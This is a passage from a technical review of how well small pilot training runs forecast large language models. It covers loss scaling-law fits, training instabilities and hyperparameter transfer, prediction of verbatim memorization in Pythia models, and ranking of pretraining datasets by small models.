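The full set of runs took 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the search for good hyperparameters took another 2.04 × 10²⁰. The total is about 0.06% of the compute used for Chinchilla, and the forecast of the best model size at Chinchilla's budget was within 15% of its actual size. The team concluded that it could have found similar hyperparameters using only models of up to 57 million parameters, with about 7% of the compute the search had used. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run would have roughly doubled the compute for the main experiment,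 because each model would have needed a separate run for each budget.

More compute improves a forecast only if the method is sound. The reproduction of Kaplan's method used about as much compute as the corrected runs, not counting the search, and gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.85 for the exponent, which is far from 0.5. This narrow interval reflects only the random noise in the runs, not the faults in warmup, batch size and counting that all the runs shared.

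### Errors built into the fitting method

The way a developer fits the curve can cause errors even if every measurement is perfect. Porian and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues and many industrial laboratories have used IsoFLOP grids, like the one for Delphi, to find the best model size. For each compute budget, the developer plots the losses against the logarithm of model size. The losses form a valley, so the developer fits a parabola to them and takes its lowest point as the best size. The developer then fits a straight line through the logarithms of these best sizes to predict the best size for larger budgets.

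In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that this procedure is biased. A parabola is symmetrical, but the loss curve it is fitted to is symmetrical only if the exponents α and β in the scaling law are equal. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, 0.34 and 0.28, the reducible loss is 41% above the minimum for a model 16 times too small, but 37% above it for a model 16 times too large. The steeper rise on the small side shifts the bottom of the fitted parabola towards larger models.

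With evenly spaced sizes centred on the true optimum, the shift is the same at every compute budget. The developer therefore gets the right exponent but a wrong constant, and recommends too few tokens by the same percentage at any scale. Czech and colleagues computed the error for noise-free losses at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, extrapolated to 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Range of model sizes at each budget | Hoffmann's exponents (0.34 and 0.28) | Very unequal exponents (0.46 and 0.15) |
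|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 times the best size | 0.3% too few tokens | 1.7% too few |
| 1/16 to 16 times the best size | 5.1% too few tokens | 23% too few |

Developers don't know the best size in advance, so they rarely centre the range on it. If the range is off-centre by the same factor at every budget, the constant is wrong again. If it drifts further off-centre as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows with how far they extrapolate. Narrow ranges reduce the error from asymmetry but increase the error from poor centring. In simulations that combined the two, the recommended number of tokens was off by as much as 35%.

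To estimate the cost in a real case, Czech and colleagues read the IsoFLOP measurements for Llama 3 off a chart published by Meta and compared the parabola method with a direct fit of all five constants of the scaling law. For the compute of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the parabola method gave about 60% more tokens than the direct fit, and correspondingly fewer parameters. According to the direct fit, a developer could have reached the same loss with 6.5% less compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million), by using its split between parameters and tokens.

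The asymmetry of the valley can explain only a small part of this discrepancy, because the two exponents for Llama 3 are nearly equal. In a simulation with those exponents and a threefold drift in the centre, only 0.2% of the compute was wasted. Most of the discrepancy came from the measurements. When Czech and colleagues removed points too far to one side and budgets where the valley was almost flat, the two methods nearly agreed. The same filters reduced the estimated waste for Hoffmann's data from 37.9% to 12.5%.

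These estimates of waste come from a fitted law and assume that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct. Czech and colleagues did not train a competing model to confirm them. Even so, in the Llama 3 case, a 60% error in the number of tokens wasted only a modest share of the compute, because loss changes little near the optimum. An IsoFLOP grid can therefore still forecast loss well, as it did for Delphi.

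Researchers disagree about the remedy. Li and colleagues advise fitting fewer constants at a time, as the IsoFLOP method does with its parabolas, because a program that searches for all five constants can settle on different answers depending on where it starts. Czech and colleagues reply that the program can search over only α and β and calculate the other three constants directly from them and the data. In noisy simulations with very unequal exponents and drifting centres, the largest error in the exponent a was 34% with this method and 716% with parabolas. When they removed both sources of bias, the parabola method's estimates still had about eight times the variance, so it would need roughly eight times as many measurements for the same precision.

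### Curves that bend beyond the pilots

The errors described so far come from the small runs or the curve fit, and a developer can in principle correct them. A forecast can also fail because the loss curve changes slope at a size larger than any of the small runs reached.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula for such curves. It joins several power laws smoothly, and each change of slope is called a break. With one break, the formula is:

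y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

- y is the loss or another measure of performance, and x is the scale, such as compute.
- a is the limit that y approaches, and b sets the size of the part above it.
- c₀ is the slope before the break, on logarithmic axes and ignoring a, and c₀ + c₁ is the slope after it.
- d is the value of x at which the break occurs.
- f controls how gradual the break is.

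The paper reports that a few breaks are usually enough and that the formula extrapolates quite accurately. Whether a developer can foresee a break depends on f, which sets how sharp the break is. Suppose the largest pilot has one tenth of the compute at which the break occurs, and c₁ is 0.1. With a gradual break (f = 1), the reducible loss at the largest pilot is already about 1% lower than the old slope would give, which careful measurements might detect. With a sharper break (f = 0.25), the difference is about 0.0003%, which is too small for any realistic set of pilots to reveal.

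The extra flexibility also makes the formula harder to fit. A formula with one break has six constants, and each further break adds three, but a developer may have trained only five model sizes. Pilot runs are often not enough to determine even the irreducible loss, so they are unlikely to determine a break's position and sharpness as well.

Breaks can occur at the small end of the ladder too. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that many curves start out flat, near the performance of an untrained model, and only gradually begin to follow a power law. A developer who includes pilots from the flat part will underestimate the slope and forecast too high a loss. Dropping the smallest models or shortest runs from the fit avoids this.

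An apparent bend in a language model's loss curve often has a simpler explanation than a break in the power law. Hoffmann et al. and Porian et al. both saw the curve flatten at higher compute, as it should when loss approaches its irreducible level. In Porian et al.'s experiments, a power law with an irreducible loss fitted the well-tuned runs and extrapolated well, but it extrapolated poorly for runs with untuned hyperparameters. They suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good hyperparameters. A developer who sees an unexpected bend in the small runs should therefore check the tuning before adding a break to the formula.

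Small runs may still leave it uncertain how much the loss curve flattens. Porian and colleagues trained a model of 901 million parameters to test their law, and its loss of 2.943 fell within the predicted trend. But when they added one measurement to the fit and then another, the estimated irreducible loss fell from 2.01 to 1.78 and then to 1.68.

### Training that becomes unstable

A scaling law's forecast applies only if the final run trains normally. In an unstable run, the loss can jump or stop improving, and may end far above the forecast. Teams training large models have reported instabilities that did not appear in smaller models with the same hyperparameters.

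*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) describes a way to study these failures with little compute. It focuses on two that earlier teams had seen in large models. Both involve logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In one, the logits in the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, grow too large. In the other, the logits at the model's output drift away from the logarithms of the probabilities they represent.

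The researchers trained small models at a range of learning rates, and both instabilities appeared at high rates. The remedies earlier teams had used on large models worked equally well on the small ones. By combining several techniques, the researchers could train small models to similar losses across learning rates that differed by orders of magnitude.

A developer can use this result to make pilots more informative. Pilots run only at the best learning rate may give no sign of trouble, while pilots run well above it can show which failures the design is prone to and whether a remedy works. The paper also describes two cases in which the researchers predicted an instability before it emerged, by tracking how the size of the model's internal signals and gradients changed with scale. (Gradients are the quantities that determine each update to the parameters.)

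Reproducing training failures in small models works best when someone has already seen the failure at large scale, because researchers then know what to reproduce and which signals to track. Reproducing two known instabilities doesn't show that small models can reveal every kind of instability that a much larger run might meet.

### Carrying hyperparameters up to the final run

Even if the small runs are well tuned and the scaling law is right, the final run will miss the forecast if its own hyperparameters are poor. Developers usually can't try several values at full scale, so they must also extrapolate good settings from small models.

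One approach is to fit a power law to the best values, as Porian and colleagues did for batch size and learning rate. The Chinese company DeepSeek had earlier fitted similar laws. For the models in Porian's study, the two sets of laws gave batch sizes that differed by less than 60%, but learning rates that differed by a factor of two to three. Porian and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two teams used different weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each update.

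The other common approach is the maximal update parametrization, or μP. It adjusts the model so that the best learning rate stays the same as the model gets wider. Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. In a typical version, a model eight times as wide starts with smaller random parameters, and its hidden layers use one eighth of that rate. This is meant to make training proceed similarly at every width, so that a developer can tune a narrow model and reuse the settings on a wider one.

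*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) tested whether the best learning rate changes with model size, using models of 0.24, 0.7, 2.27 and 8.02 billion parameters, all with 48 layers. The same learning rate was best at every size, out of eight tested between 0.0001 and 0.03. But neighbouring rates differed by factors of about 1.7 to 3, so smaller shifts might not have shown up. The test was also limited because each model trained on only 1.3 billion tokens, or about 0.16 tokens per parameter for the largest.

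μP does not correct for the length of training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best learning rate transferred across widths under μP, but longer runs needed a lower one. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites several studies in which μP helped mainly early in training, unless the developer also adjusted weight decay. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues that developers should transfer the effective learning rate, which depends on both the learning rate and weight decay. That would help explain why teams that use different weight decay arrive at different rules for the learning rate.

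Depth causes similar trouble. In experiments on image recognition, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a small 12-layer model and used μP to set the learning rate of larger ones. This worked for wider models of the same depth, but a much deeper model's accuracy stalled in the middle of training, probably because the learning rate was too high for the extra layers. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that too low a learning rate in just one layer made training unstable. This was the embedding layer, which turns each token into the numbers that the network works with.

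It is less clear how precisely the final run's hyperparameters must be set. Lourie and colleagues found that larger models tolerate a wider range of hyperparameters, so roughly right values may be enough. They tried to model how the best configuration changes with size but found no method that worked consistently, and assuming no change was hard to improve on. But those experiments stopped at 268 million parameters, and instabilities in much larger models show that settings that work well in pilots can still fail in the final run. A safer plan is to keep the depth and tokens per parameter of the largest pilots close to those of the final run, and to check the transferred settings at two or more sizes before relying on them.

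## Can pilot runs tell which training texts a large model will memorize?

Small runs can closely forecast a large model's loss, which is an average over a great deal of text, but it is much harder to forecast whether the model will be able to reproduce a particular passage verbatim.

Biderman and colleagues posed this question in 2023 and tested both kinds of pilot run, using small models and the target model stopped early. Neither gave a reliable forecast with little compute. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still describe the core question as open.

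### The Pythia experiment

The 2023 study used Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. The eight models in the study have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They suit the question because EleutherAI trained them all on the same 146 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, in the same order, and published that order.

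To test a sequence, the researchers gave a model its first 32 tokens and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. The sequence counted as memorized if the model's next 32 tokens matched the original exactly. They tested only the first 64 tokens of each sequence because running a model over text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so testing all the text at each of their seven checkpoints would have taken more compute than the training itself.

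The 12-billion-parameter model memorized 1.62% of the passages. The researchers then used each smaller model's list of memorized passages as a forecast for the 12B model:

| Pilot model | Precision | Recall | Passages memorized, relative to the 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 21% |
| 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 30% |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 43% |
| 1.0B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 55% |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 60% |
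| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 72% |
| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 90% |

(The last column follows from the other two, as explained below.)

Passages picked at random would be right 1.6% of the time, so even the smallest model's precision was nearly sixty times better than chance. But an engineer who wants to keep private details out of the final model cares more about recall. The 70M model missed four out of five of the passages that the 12B model memorized, and a model a hundred times larger than the 70M model still missed one in five.

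### Why small models miss most cases

Precision and recall are linked by a simple identity:

recall = precision × (number memorized by the pilot / number memorized by the target)

Recall equals precision multiplied by the number of passages the pilot model memorizes, divided by the number the target model memorizes. For the 70M model, this is 0.956 × 0.206 = 0.197. Its recall is low mainly because it memorizes only about a fifth as many passages as the target. Even if all its forecasts had been right, recall would have been only 0.206.

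*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that larger models memorize more of their training data. A forecast that lists only the passages the pilot memorized must therefore have low recall when the target model is much larger. Better tuning or repeated runs at the same size would not help much. The engineer needs either a larger pilot or a rule that flags more passages than the pilot memorized.

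Applying these figures to a million passages shows how little a negative result from a small pilot tells the engineer:

| Pilot | Passages flagged | Memorized passages missed | Chance that the 12B model memorizes an unflagged passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16,200 | 1.6% |
| 70M | 3,300 | 13,000 | 1.3% |
| 1.4B | 9,700 | 7,200 | 0.7% |
| 6.9B | 14,600 | 3,300 | 0.3% |

If the 70M model cannot recite a passage, the risk that the 12B model will recite it falls only from 1.6% to 1.3%. Both figures are averages over the whole dataset, and the passages an engineer worries about may be more or less likely to be memorized than average.

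Biderman and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the experiment. When they required 64 matching tokens instead of 32, recall fell to 0.140 for the 70M model and 0.775 for the 6.9B model, while precision barely changed. On a second set of Pythia models, trained on a copy of the Pile with duplicates removed, recall was 0.218 and 0.807 for the same two sizes.

An experiment on different data gives a similar result. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) took trained Pythia models and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on a million new passages. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given a prompt of 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50. Their counts imply that the 1.4B model, pooled over three runs, memorized about 1,700 passages and the 12B model about 3,300, with 1,372 in common. As a forecast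 of what the 12B model would memorize, the 1.4B model's list would have had a precision of 81% and a recall of 41%. The identity again explains the low recall, because the smaller model memorized only about half as many passages.

*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) found that longer prompts bring out more memorized text, and that the increase is greater in larger models. With prompts longer than 32 tokens, a small pilot might therefore miss an even larger share of the text the target model can reproduce.

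### Small models compared with early checkpoints

Biderman and colleagues also tested six checkpoints of the 12B model against the finished model. All Pythia models read the same number of tokens, so a small model's share of the target's compute is roughly its share of the parameters. This puts both kinds of pilot on one scale:

| Pilot | Share of the target's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
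| 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B, after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8B model | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B, after 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 12B, after 65 million | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B, after 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B, after 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B, after 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

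The small models needed less compute than the checkpoints to reach a given recall. At 58% of the target's compute, the 6.9B model identified 80% of the memorized passages, while the checkpoint identified 71%. Only the last checkpoint tested had a recall above 90%, and by then the engineer would have used most of the compute that the pilot was meant to save.

An earlier draft of the study reported much higher recall for checkpoints. The researchers traced this to an error in their analysis code and corrected both the figures and their conclusions. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that intermediate checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller, fully trained models do. The corrected figures support the opposite conclusion, so their claim may be based on the earlier draft.

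The comparison is not exact, though, because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences, which were all the earliest checkpoint had been trained on. A checkpoint gives no information about text that comes later in the training order. If the passages memorized by the finished model were spread evenly over training, the first checkpoint would have identified half of those in the first 16% of training, or about 8% of the total.

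Biderman and colleagues also compared models of different sizes that had used the same amount of compute, some of them trained only partway. Below about 1% of the final run's budget, larger models stopped early gave better forecasts than smaller models trained for longer. Between about 1% and 10%, size made no difference, and from about 10% the smallest model was best. With 12% of the budget, for example, an engineer could train a 1.4B model on all the text, a 2.8B model on half of it, or the 12B model on about an eighth, and the 1.4B model would be the best choice.

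For budgets above 1% of the target's compute, they therefore recommend the smallest model that can use the compute without training on more tokens than the final run will. Below 1% the choice matters less, because recall is poor anyway. The 70M model used about 0.6% and identified a fifth of the cases. Loss roughly follows a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, but recall did not, so engineers have no simple formula for how much compute a given recall would take.

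### Placing sensitive texts early

Biderman and colleagues also advise engineers to put sensitive passages at the beginning of the training data, so that even a short pilot run includes them. They had reason to think this order would be harmless, because an earlier Pythia study had found that a passage's position in the data didn't affect whether the model memorized it.

According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues, later studies with better methods confirmed that models are more likely to memorize text that appears later in training. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted chosen passages, some of them 256 times, into the training data at different stages. Memorization of a passage increased as copies appeared, peaked after the last one, and then faded. Models trained on the passages only early in training retained them less well than models trained on them late.

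The new evidence gives engineers another reason to follow the advice to place sensitive texts early in training, since this should also make the final model less likely to recite them. A test shortly after the model trains on these texts would tend to overstate the final risk and give false alarms. But a forecast made with the texts at the start does not apply to a final run in which they come near the end.

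Every copy of a passage also needs to move to the front. By the identity above, the first checkpoint of the 12B model had memorized only about 54% as many of the first 23 million passages as the finished model had. Memorization of these passages grew overall after that checkpoint, possibly because the later data contained more copies of some of them. If an engineer moves one copy and misses the others, the test result could be reassuring even though the finished model recites the passage.

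It is also unclear how early in training sensitive texts should appear. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite evidence that models memorize text most readily between 10% and 20% of the way through training, when they have learned enough language to store a passage. Sensitive texts may therefore be safer at the very start than slightly later.

### How much depends on chance

It is unclear how much of the pilots' error comes from their smaller size or shorter training and how much from chance. If two 12B models differed only in their random seed and had 85% of their memorized passages in common, a pilot could hardly be expected to do better than 85%. Biderman and colleagues could not measure this limit because they had one run of each size.

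Models now exist for measuring this at small sizes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different starting parameters and data orders. They did not compare what the versions had memorized, which would take some work because the software shuffled the documents before joining them into sequences. A passage that begins a sequence in one run may therefore fall in the middle of a sequence in another. Versions of the same size agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions, with an agreement score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

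*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers removed memorized sequences from the training data, trained a new model, and looked for removed sequences that it could still complete word for word. They found a similar number each time they repeated the training, but the overlap between runs was not very high, though a small set appeared in every run. Since the models had not read these exact sequences in training, which ones they complete may depend more on chance than which ordinary text they memorize.

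Fine-tuned models seem to agree more on what they memorize. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, the 1.4B Pythia model memorized a core of the same passages in all three runs, along with 96% of the passages that a 1B model had memorized. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) trained a sentiment classifier on movie reviews with three seeds and ranked the training examples by how strongly each model had memorized them. The correlations between the rankings were 0.98 to 0.99. But fine-tuning runs usually start from the same trained model, which probably makes them more alike than runs from scratch.

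The memorization test itself adds some noise. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) retested sequences from the published lists of what each Pythia model had memorized, and could not reproduce 10% to 20% of them on the same models. They suspect small numerical differences between computer systems, which can change the most probable token when two candidates are nearly tied. Under an all-or-nothing test, one such change makes a memorized passage count as unmemorized. A perfect forecast could therefore look 10% to 20% wrong if it was scored on one system and checked on another.

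### What the text itself reveals

Biderman and colleagues did not use the passages' content, but suggested that future work should. The most obvious clue is repetition. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) examined a sample of sequences and found that 94% of those memorized by the 6.9B Pythia model occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples, which is about 29 times over the whole of training.

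An engineer can count copies without training a model, and the count should catch most of the passages at risk. It may also flag many that the model won't memorize, because the 94% is a share of memorized passages, not of frequent ones. The remaining 6% also matter, since a private detail may appear only once or twice. Eichin and colleagues found enough memorized sequences with five copies or fewer to study them as a separate group. Some sequences that seem memorized despite having few copies are not, because a model can often complete a standard form or a predictable list without having stored it.

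Borkar and colleagues used data with no duplicate sequences, so repetition can't explain their results. The passages their models consistently memorized were easy to compress and predict. An ordinary file-compression program can therefore help narrow the search for texts that a large model will memorize.

When researchers fine-tuned models from three families, Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, on the same data, the families had no memorized passages in common. This was true even though measures of how compressible each passage was agreed closely across the families, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The memorized passages may have differed partly because each family divides text into tokens differently, so a 50-token prompt ends at a different word. A pilot from another model family would therefore not have identified the exact passages the target memorized, even if the two models had been the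 same size.

### Buying recall with false alarms

The simplest way to flag more passages is to relax the test for the pilot, for example by requiring it to reproduce at least 20 of a passage's 32 tokens instead of all of them. This only adds passages to the list, so recall can't fall, but precision probably will. Biderman and colleagues reported results only for exact matches, so the size of this trade-off for their pilots is unknown.

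Partial matches seem to provide useful information. Chen and colleagues sorted passages into five levels by the share of tokens that a Pythia model reproduced, and tracked them across the 410M, 2.8B and 12B models. Most passages stayed at the same level, including over 90% of those at the highest. Passages at lower levels were more likely to move. However, the lowest levels contain so many passages that if even a tiny share moved to the top, they would add many memorized passages that a relaxed test might still miss.

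Eichin and colleagues found that partial memory also appears early in training. After 10,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 1B Pythia model ranked the correct token first more than 80% of the time in passages that the finished model would memorize, almost twice the rate for other passages. Many of these passages would still have failed the exact test, which requires 32 correct tokens in a row. A model that got each token right with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, would pass only about half the time.

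They then trained a predictor to separate the two groups using measurements from a single checkpoint. One version used only the model's loss on the passage. Another added measures of how sensitive that loss was to changes in the parameters, and of whether updates from the passage itself, from other training data and from weight decay tended to lower or raise it. At step 10,000, or 7% of the way through training, the accuracies were:

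| Model | Loss only | Loss and the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 77.3% | 88.3% |

The extra measures helped more in the larger model. That model predicts ordinary text well, so a low loss is a weaker sign of memorization.

These accuracies come from 128 passages, half of them memorized, whereas only one or two in a hundred passages in the real data are. If the 6.9B predictor is equally accurate on memorized and unmemorized passages, it would catch 88% of the memorized ones but also flag 12% of the others, so only about one in ten flagged passages would be memorized. By comparison, the earliest checkpoint that Biderman and colleagues tested for the same model, 16% of the way through training, had a recall of 0.513 and a precision of 0.919 under the exact test.

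Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how the engineer uses the flags. If a single flag is enough to abandon the run, the predictor is useless, because a list of a hundred harmless passages would produce about twelve false alarms. If the engineer instead deletes or rewrites the flagged passages, twelve unnecessary edits would matter little.

The predictor can't yet be used for forecasting, because Eichin and colleagues trained it on passages they already knew the finished model had memorized. An engineer wouldn't have that information before the final run. The engineer could instead train the predictor on a small finished model and apply it to a checkpoint of the target model, but Eichin and colleagues did not test whether it would transfer. They present it as a proof of concept and note that computing the extra measures for an entire training set is infeasible. Computing them for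 a short list of sensitive passages would be much more manageable.

Chen and colleagues trained a different predictor, a small language model that uses the context to predict which tokens a Pythia model will reproduce. It did worse on memorized text than on unmemorized text, so it too was weaker on the cases that matter most to the engineer.

### A more successful case: fine-tuned classifiers

Early forecasts have worked better for models that learn to choose among a few labels. In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions. Such models don't reproduce their training data, so memorization had to be defined differently. The researchers trained 100 further models on random parts of the data. They counted an example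 as memorized if the response of the model being tested was at least 55 times more typical of models trained on that example than of models that were not.

To make the forecast, they paused training once the median loss had fallen by 95%, which took between 0.2 and 0.4 of a pass through the data. They then measured how well the model's internal representation of each question fitted its label, and flagged the examples where the fit was poor. The model had by then learned the general patterns but not yet memorized the flagged examples, so an engineer could still remove them.

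With the default threshold, the method caught 65.8% of memorized examples on average and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the others. Dentan and colleagues also adapted Biderman and colleagues' approach to the same models, flagging only what the paused model had already memorized. This did little better than chance because the model had memorized so little by then. It also took about 50 times as much compute, since checking for memorization required many extra models.

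The gain in recall again came with more false alarms. Dentan and colleagues calculated that the earliest 6.9B Pythia checkpoint caught 51.3% of the memorized passages and wrongly flagged only about 0.05% of the unmemorized ones. Their own method catches somewhat more memorized passages but raises false alarms several hundred times as often. Its advantage over a list of exact matches is an adjustable threshold, so an engineer who can tolerate more false alarms can reduce the number of missed cases.

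Dentan and colleagues' method probably can't be carried over to pretraining unchanged. A classifier tends to memorize examples whose labels don't fit the general pattern, and this poor fit is visible before the model memorizes them. But language models tend to recite passages that are repeated or easy to predict, so a search for poorly fitting examples could overlook the passages at risk. The method also worked on an image classifier trained from scratch, where it gave even better forecasts after only 4 of 300 passes through the data, but they have not tested it on models that generate text.

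## Can pilot runs tell which data or design will be best at large scale?

Pilot runs can often show which of two datasets or designs will do better at large scale even when they forecast the final loss poorly, because errors that affect both options equally cancel out. If every pilot uses a learning rate that raises its loss by 0.05, the forecast for each option will be too high, but the gap between them will be right.

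The comparison can still go wrong if the options differ by less than the random variation between runs, or if the option that leads at small scale falls behind as the models grow. Suppose that models trained on dataset A follow the law L = 1.80 + 1.40/s^0.25 and models trained on dataset B follow L = 1.80 + 1.50/s^0.28. In these invented laws, L is the loss measured on the same text for both datasets, s is the model's size relative to the smallest pilot, and the number of training tokens grows in proportion to s.

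| Relative size | Loss with A | Loss with B | Gap | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.200 | 3.300 | 0.10 | A |
| 4 | 2.790 | 2.817 | 0.03 | A |
| 16 | 2.500 | 2.490 | 0.01 | B |
| 256 | 2.150 | 2.118 | 0.03 | B |
| 1,024 | 2.047 | 2.015 | 0.03 | B |

Dataset B starts out worse but improves faster, and the curves cross at a size of about 10. If each measured loss has a random error of about 0.01, a developer who compares one run of each at size 16 will wrongly pick A about a quarter of the time. Four runs of each lower this to about 8%. At size 4, however, a single comparison favours A about 97% of the time, and more runs at that size make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

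A developer who trains models at several sizes can see A's lead shrinking, fit a scaling law to each dataset's results and compare the extrapolations. With pilots at sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the same random errors, this would correctly favour B at size 256 about 99% of the time if the developer knew the irreducible loss. Developers normally have to estimate that loss, which makes the extrapolations much less reliable. Whether fitting scaling laws is worthwhile therefore depends on how often real curves cross and how noisy the measurements are.

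### Ranking 25 datasets

Magnusson and colleagues tested both approaches on real datasets. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The datasets included collections of web text, such as C4 and FineWeb, and variants that the team filtered, mixed or stripped of particular sources. Full training runs used 100 tokens per parameter. The team ranked the datasets by the average accuracy of the 1B models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks (standard tests), then checked how well results from smaller models predicted this ranking.

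Ranking the 25 datasets by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters gave the right order for about 80% of the 300 pairs. Each pilot takes about 2% of the compute of a target run, so running one for every dataset takes about half as much compute as one target run.

Decision accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Rankings of the datasets based on unfinished runs were as accurate as those based on finished runs that had used the same compute. This fits the idea that shared errors cancel, since stopping early holds back the models trained on every dataset.

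Some of the remaining 20% may not be real mistakes, because the target ranking itself may be wrong for close pairs. The standard deviation between 1B runs can reach 2 percentage points on a benchmark, so an average of three runs can still have a standard error of about 1.2 points.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes and comparing the extrapolations. The standard version used the two-step method of Bhagia and colleagues, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. None of the eight gave better decisions than the single-size ranking for the same compute. Even when fitted to every size up to 750 million parameters, the better versions mispredicted the 1B models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, which is enough to reverse the order of close pairs. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens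 was off by 65 points. All the runs had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the fit probably could not separate the two effects.

A ranking at a single size can't predict whether two curves will cross, so its success suggests that relatively few pairs changed order between the pilot and target sizes. Yet the measured curves crossed often, and Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Their target was also only about eight times the size of the 150M pilots, and more curves could cross over a larger gap in size.

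*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that experiments at one scale cannot show whether a dataset's advantage will persist, grow or reverse. The researchers trained 53 models per dataset, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP per model, and fitted a curve of benchmark performance for each dataset. The largest runs used more than eight times the compute of a 1B run by Magnusson's team. The researchers compared datasets using a compute multiplier, where a multiplier of 2 means that one dataset gives the same performance as another with half the compute. A multiplier that falls towards 1 as the compute budget grows suggests that the curves may be about to cross.

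### Probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scores

Small models often score close to chance on hard benchmarks, so their accuracy gives little information about the data. Accuracy improves only when a correct answer becomes more probable than every wrong one, but its probability can start rising much earlier.

Magnusson and colleagues therefore ranked the pilots by the probability they gave to the answers, while still ranking the 1B models by accuracy. With only 0.01% of the target's compute, the pilots' ranking then agreed with that of the 1B models for more than 80% of pairs on several benchmarks. These were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), and two collections of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval. That is enough compute to train a model of about 10 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. Training one for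 each of the 25 datasets would take about 0.2% of the compute of a single target run.

Probabilities gave better rankings in small pilots, but accuracy tended to do better once pilots used more than about a tenth of the target's compute. At small sizes, the total probability of all the answer options, including the wrong ones, worked about as well as the probability of the correct answer alone. The researchers suggest that this total may reflect how much text on the benchmark's subject the model has read. If so, the total would be a useful early sign of good data, but it would not show whether the model can pick the right answer.

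Some benchmarks stayed hard to predict. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the only models that did better than chance were partly trained target models. Forecasts for SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, were unreliable at every scale. Forecasts for two mathematics benchmarks stayed near chance even when the team ranked the pilots by probabilities.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to identify benchmarks that give reliable rankings. They defined two quantities:

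- Signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the average score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average.

Measuring noise directly requires training the same model many times. Heineman and colleagues did this with 20 models of 1 billion parameters, changing the starting parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), so a developer can estimate the noise from those checkpoints without extra training.

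The ratio of signal to noise in the small models accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise predicted decision accuracy well on its own. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, but models trained on different datasets also get similar scores on it.

They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer in base-2 logarithms, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table gives decision accuracy for 150M pilots and 1B targets, using Magnusson's 25 datasets:

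| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
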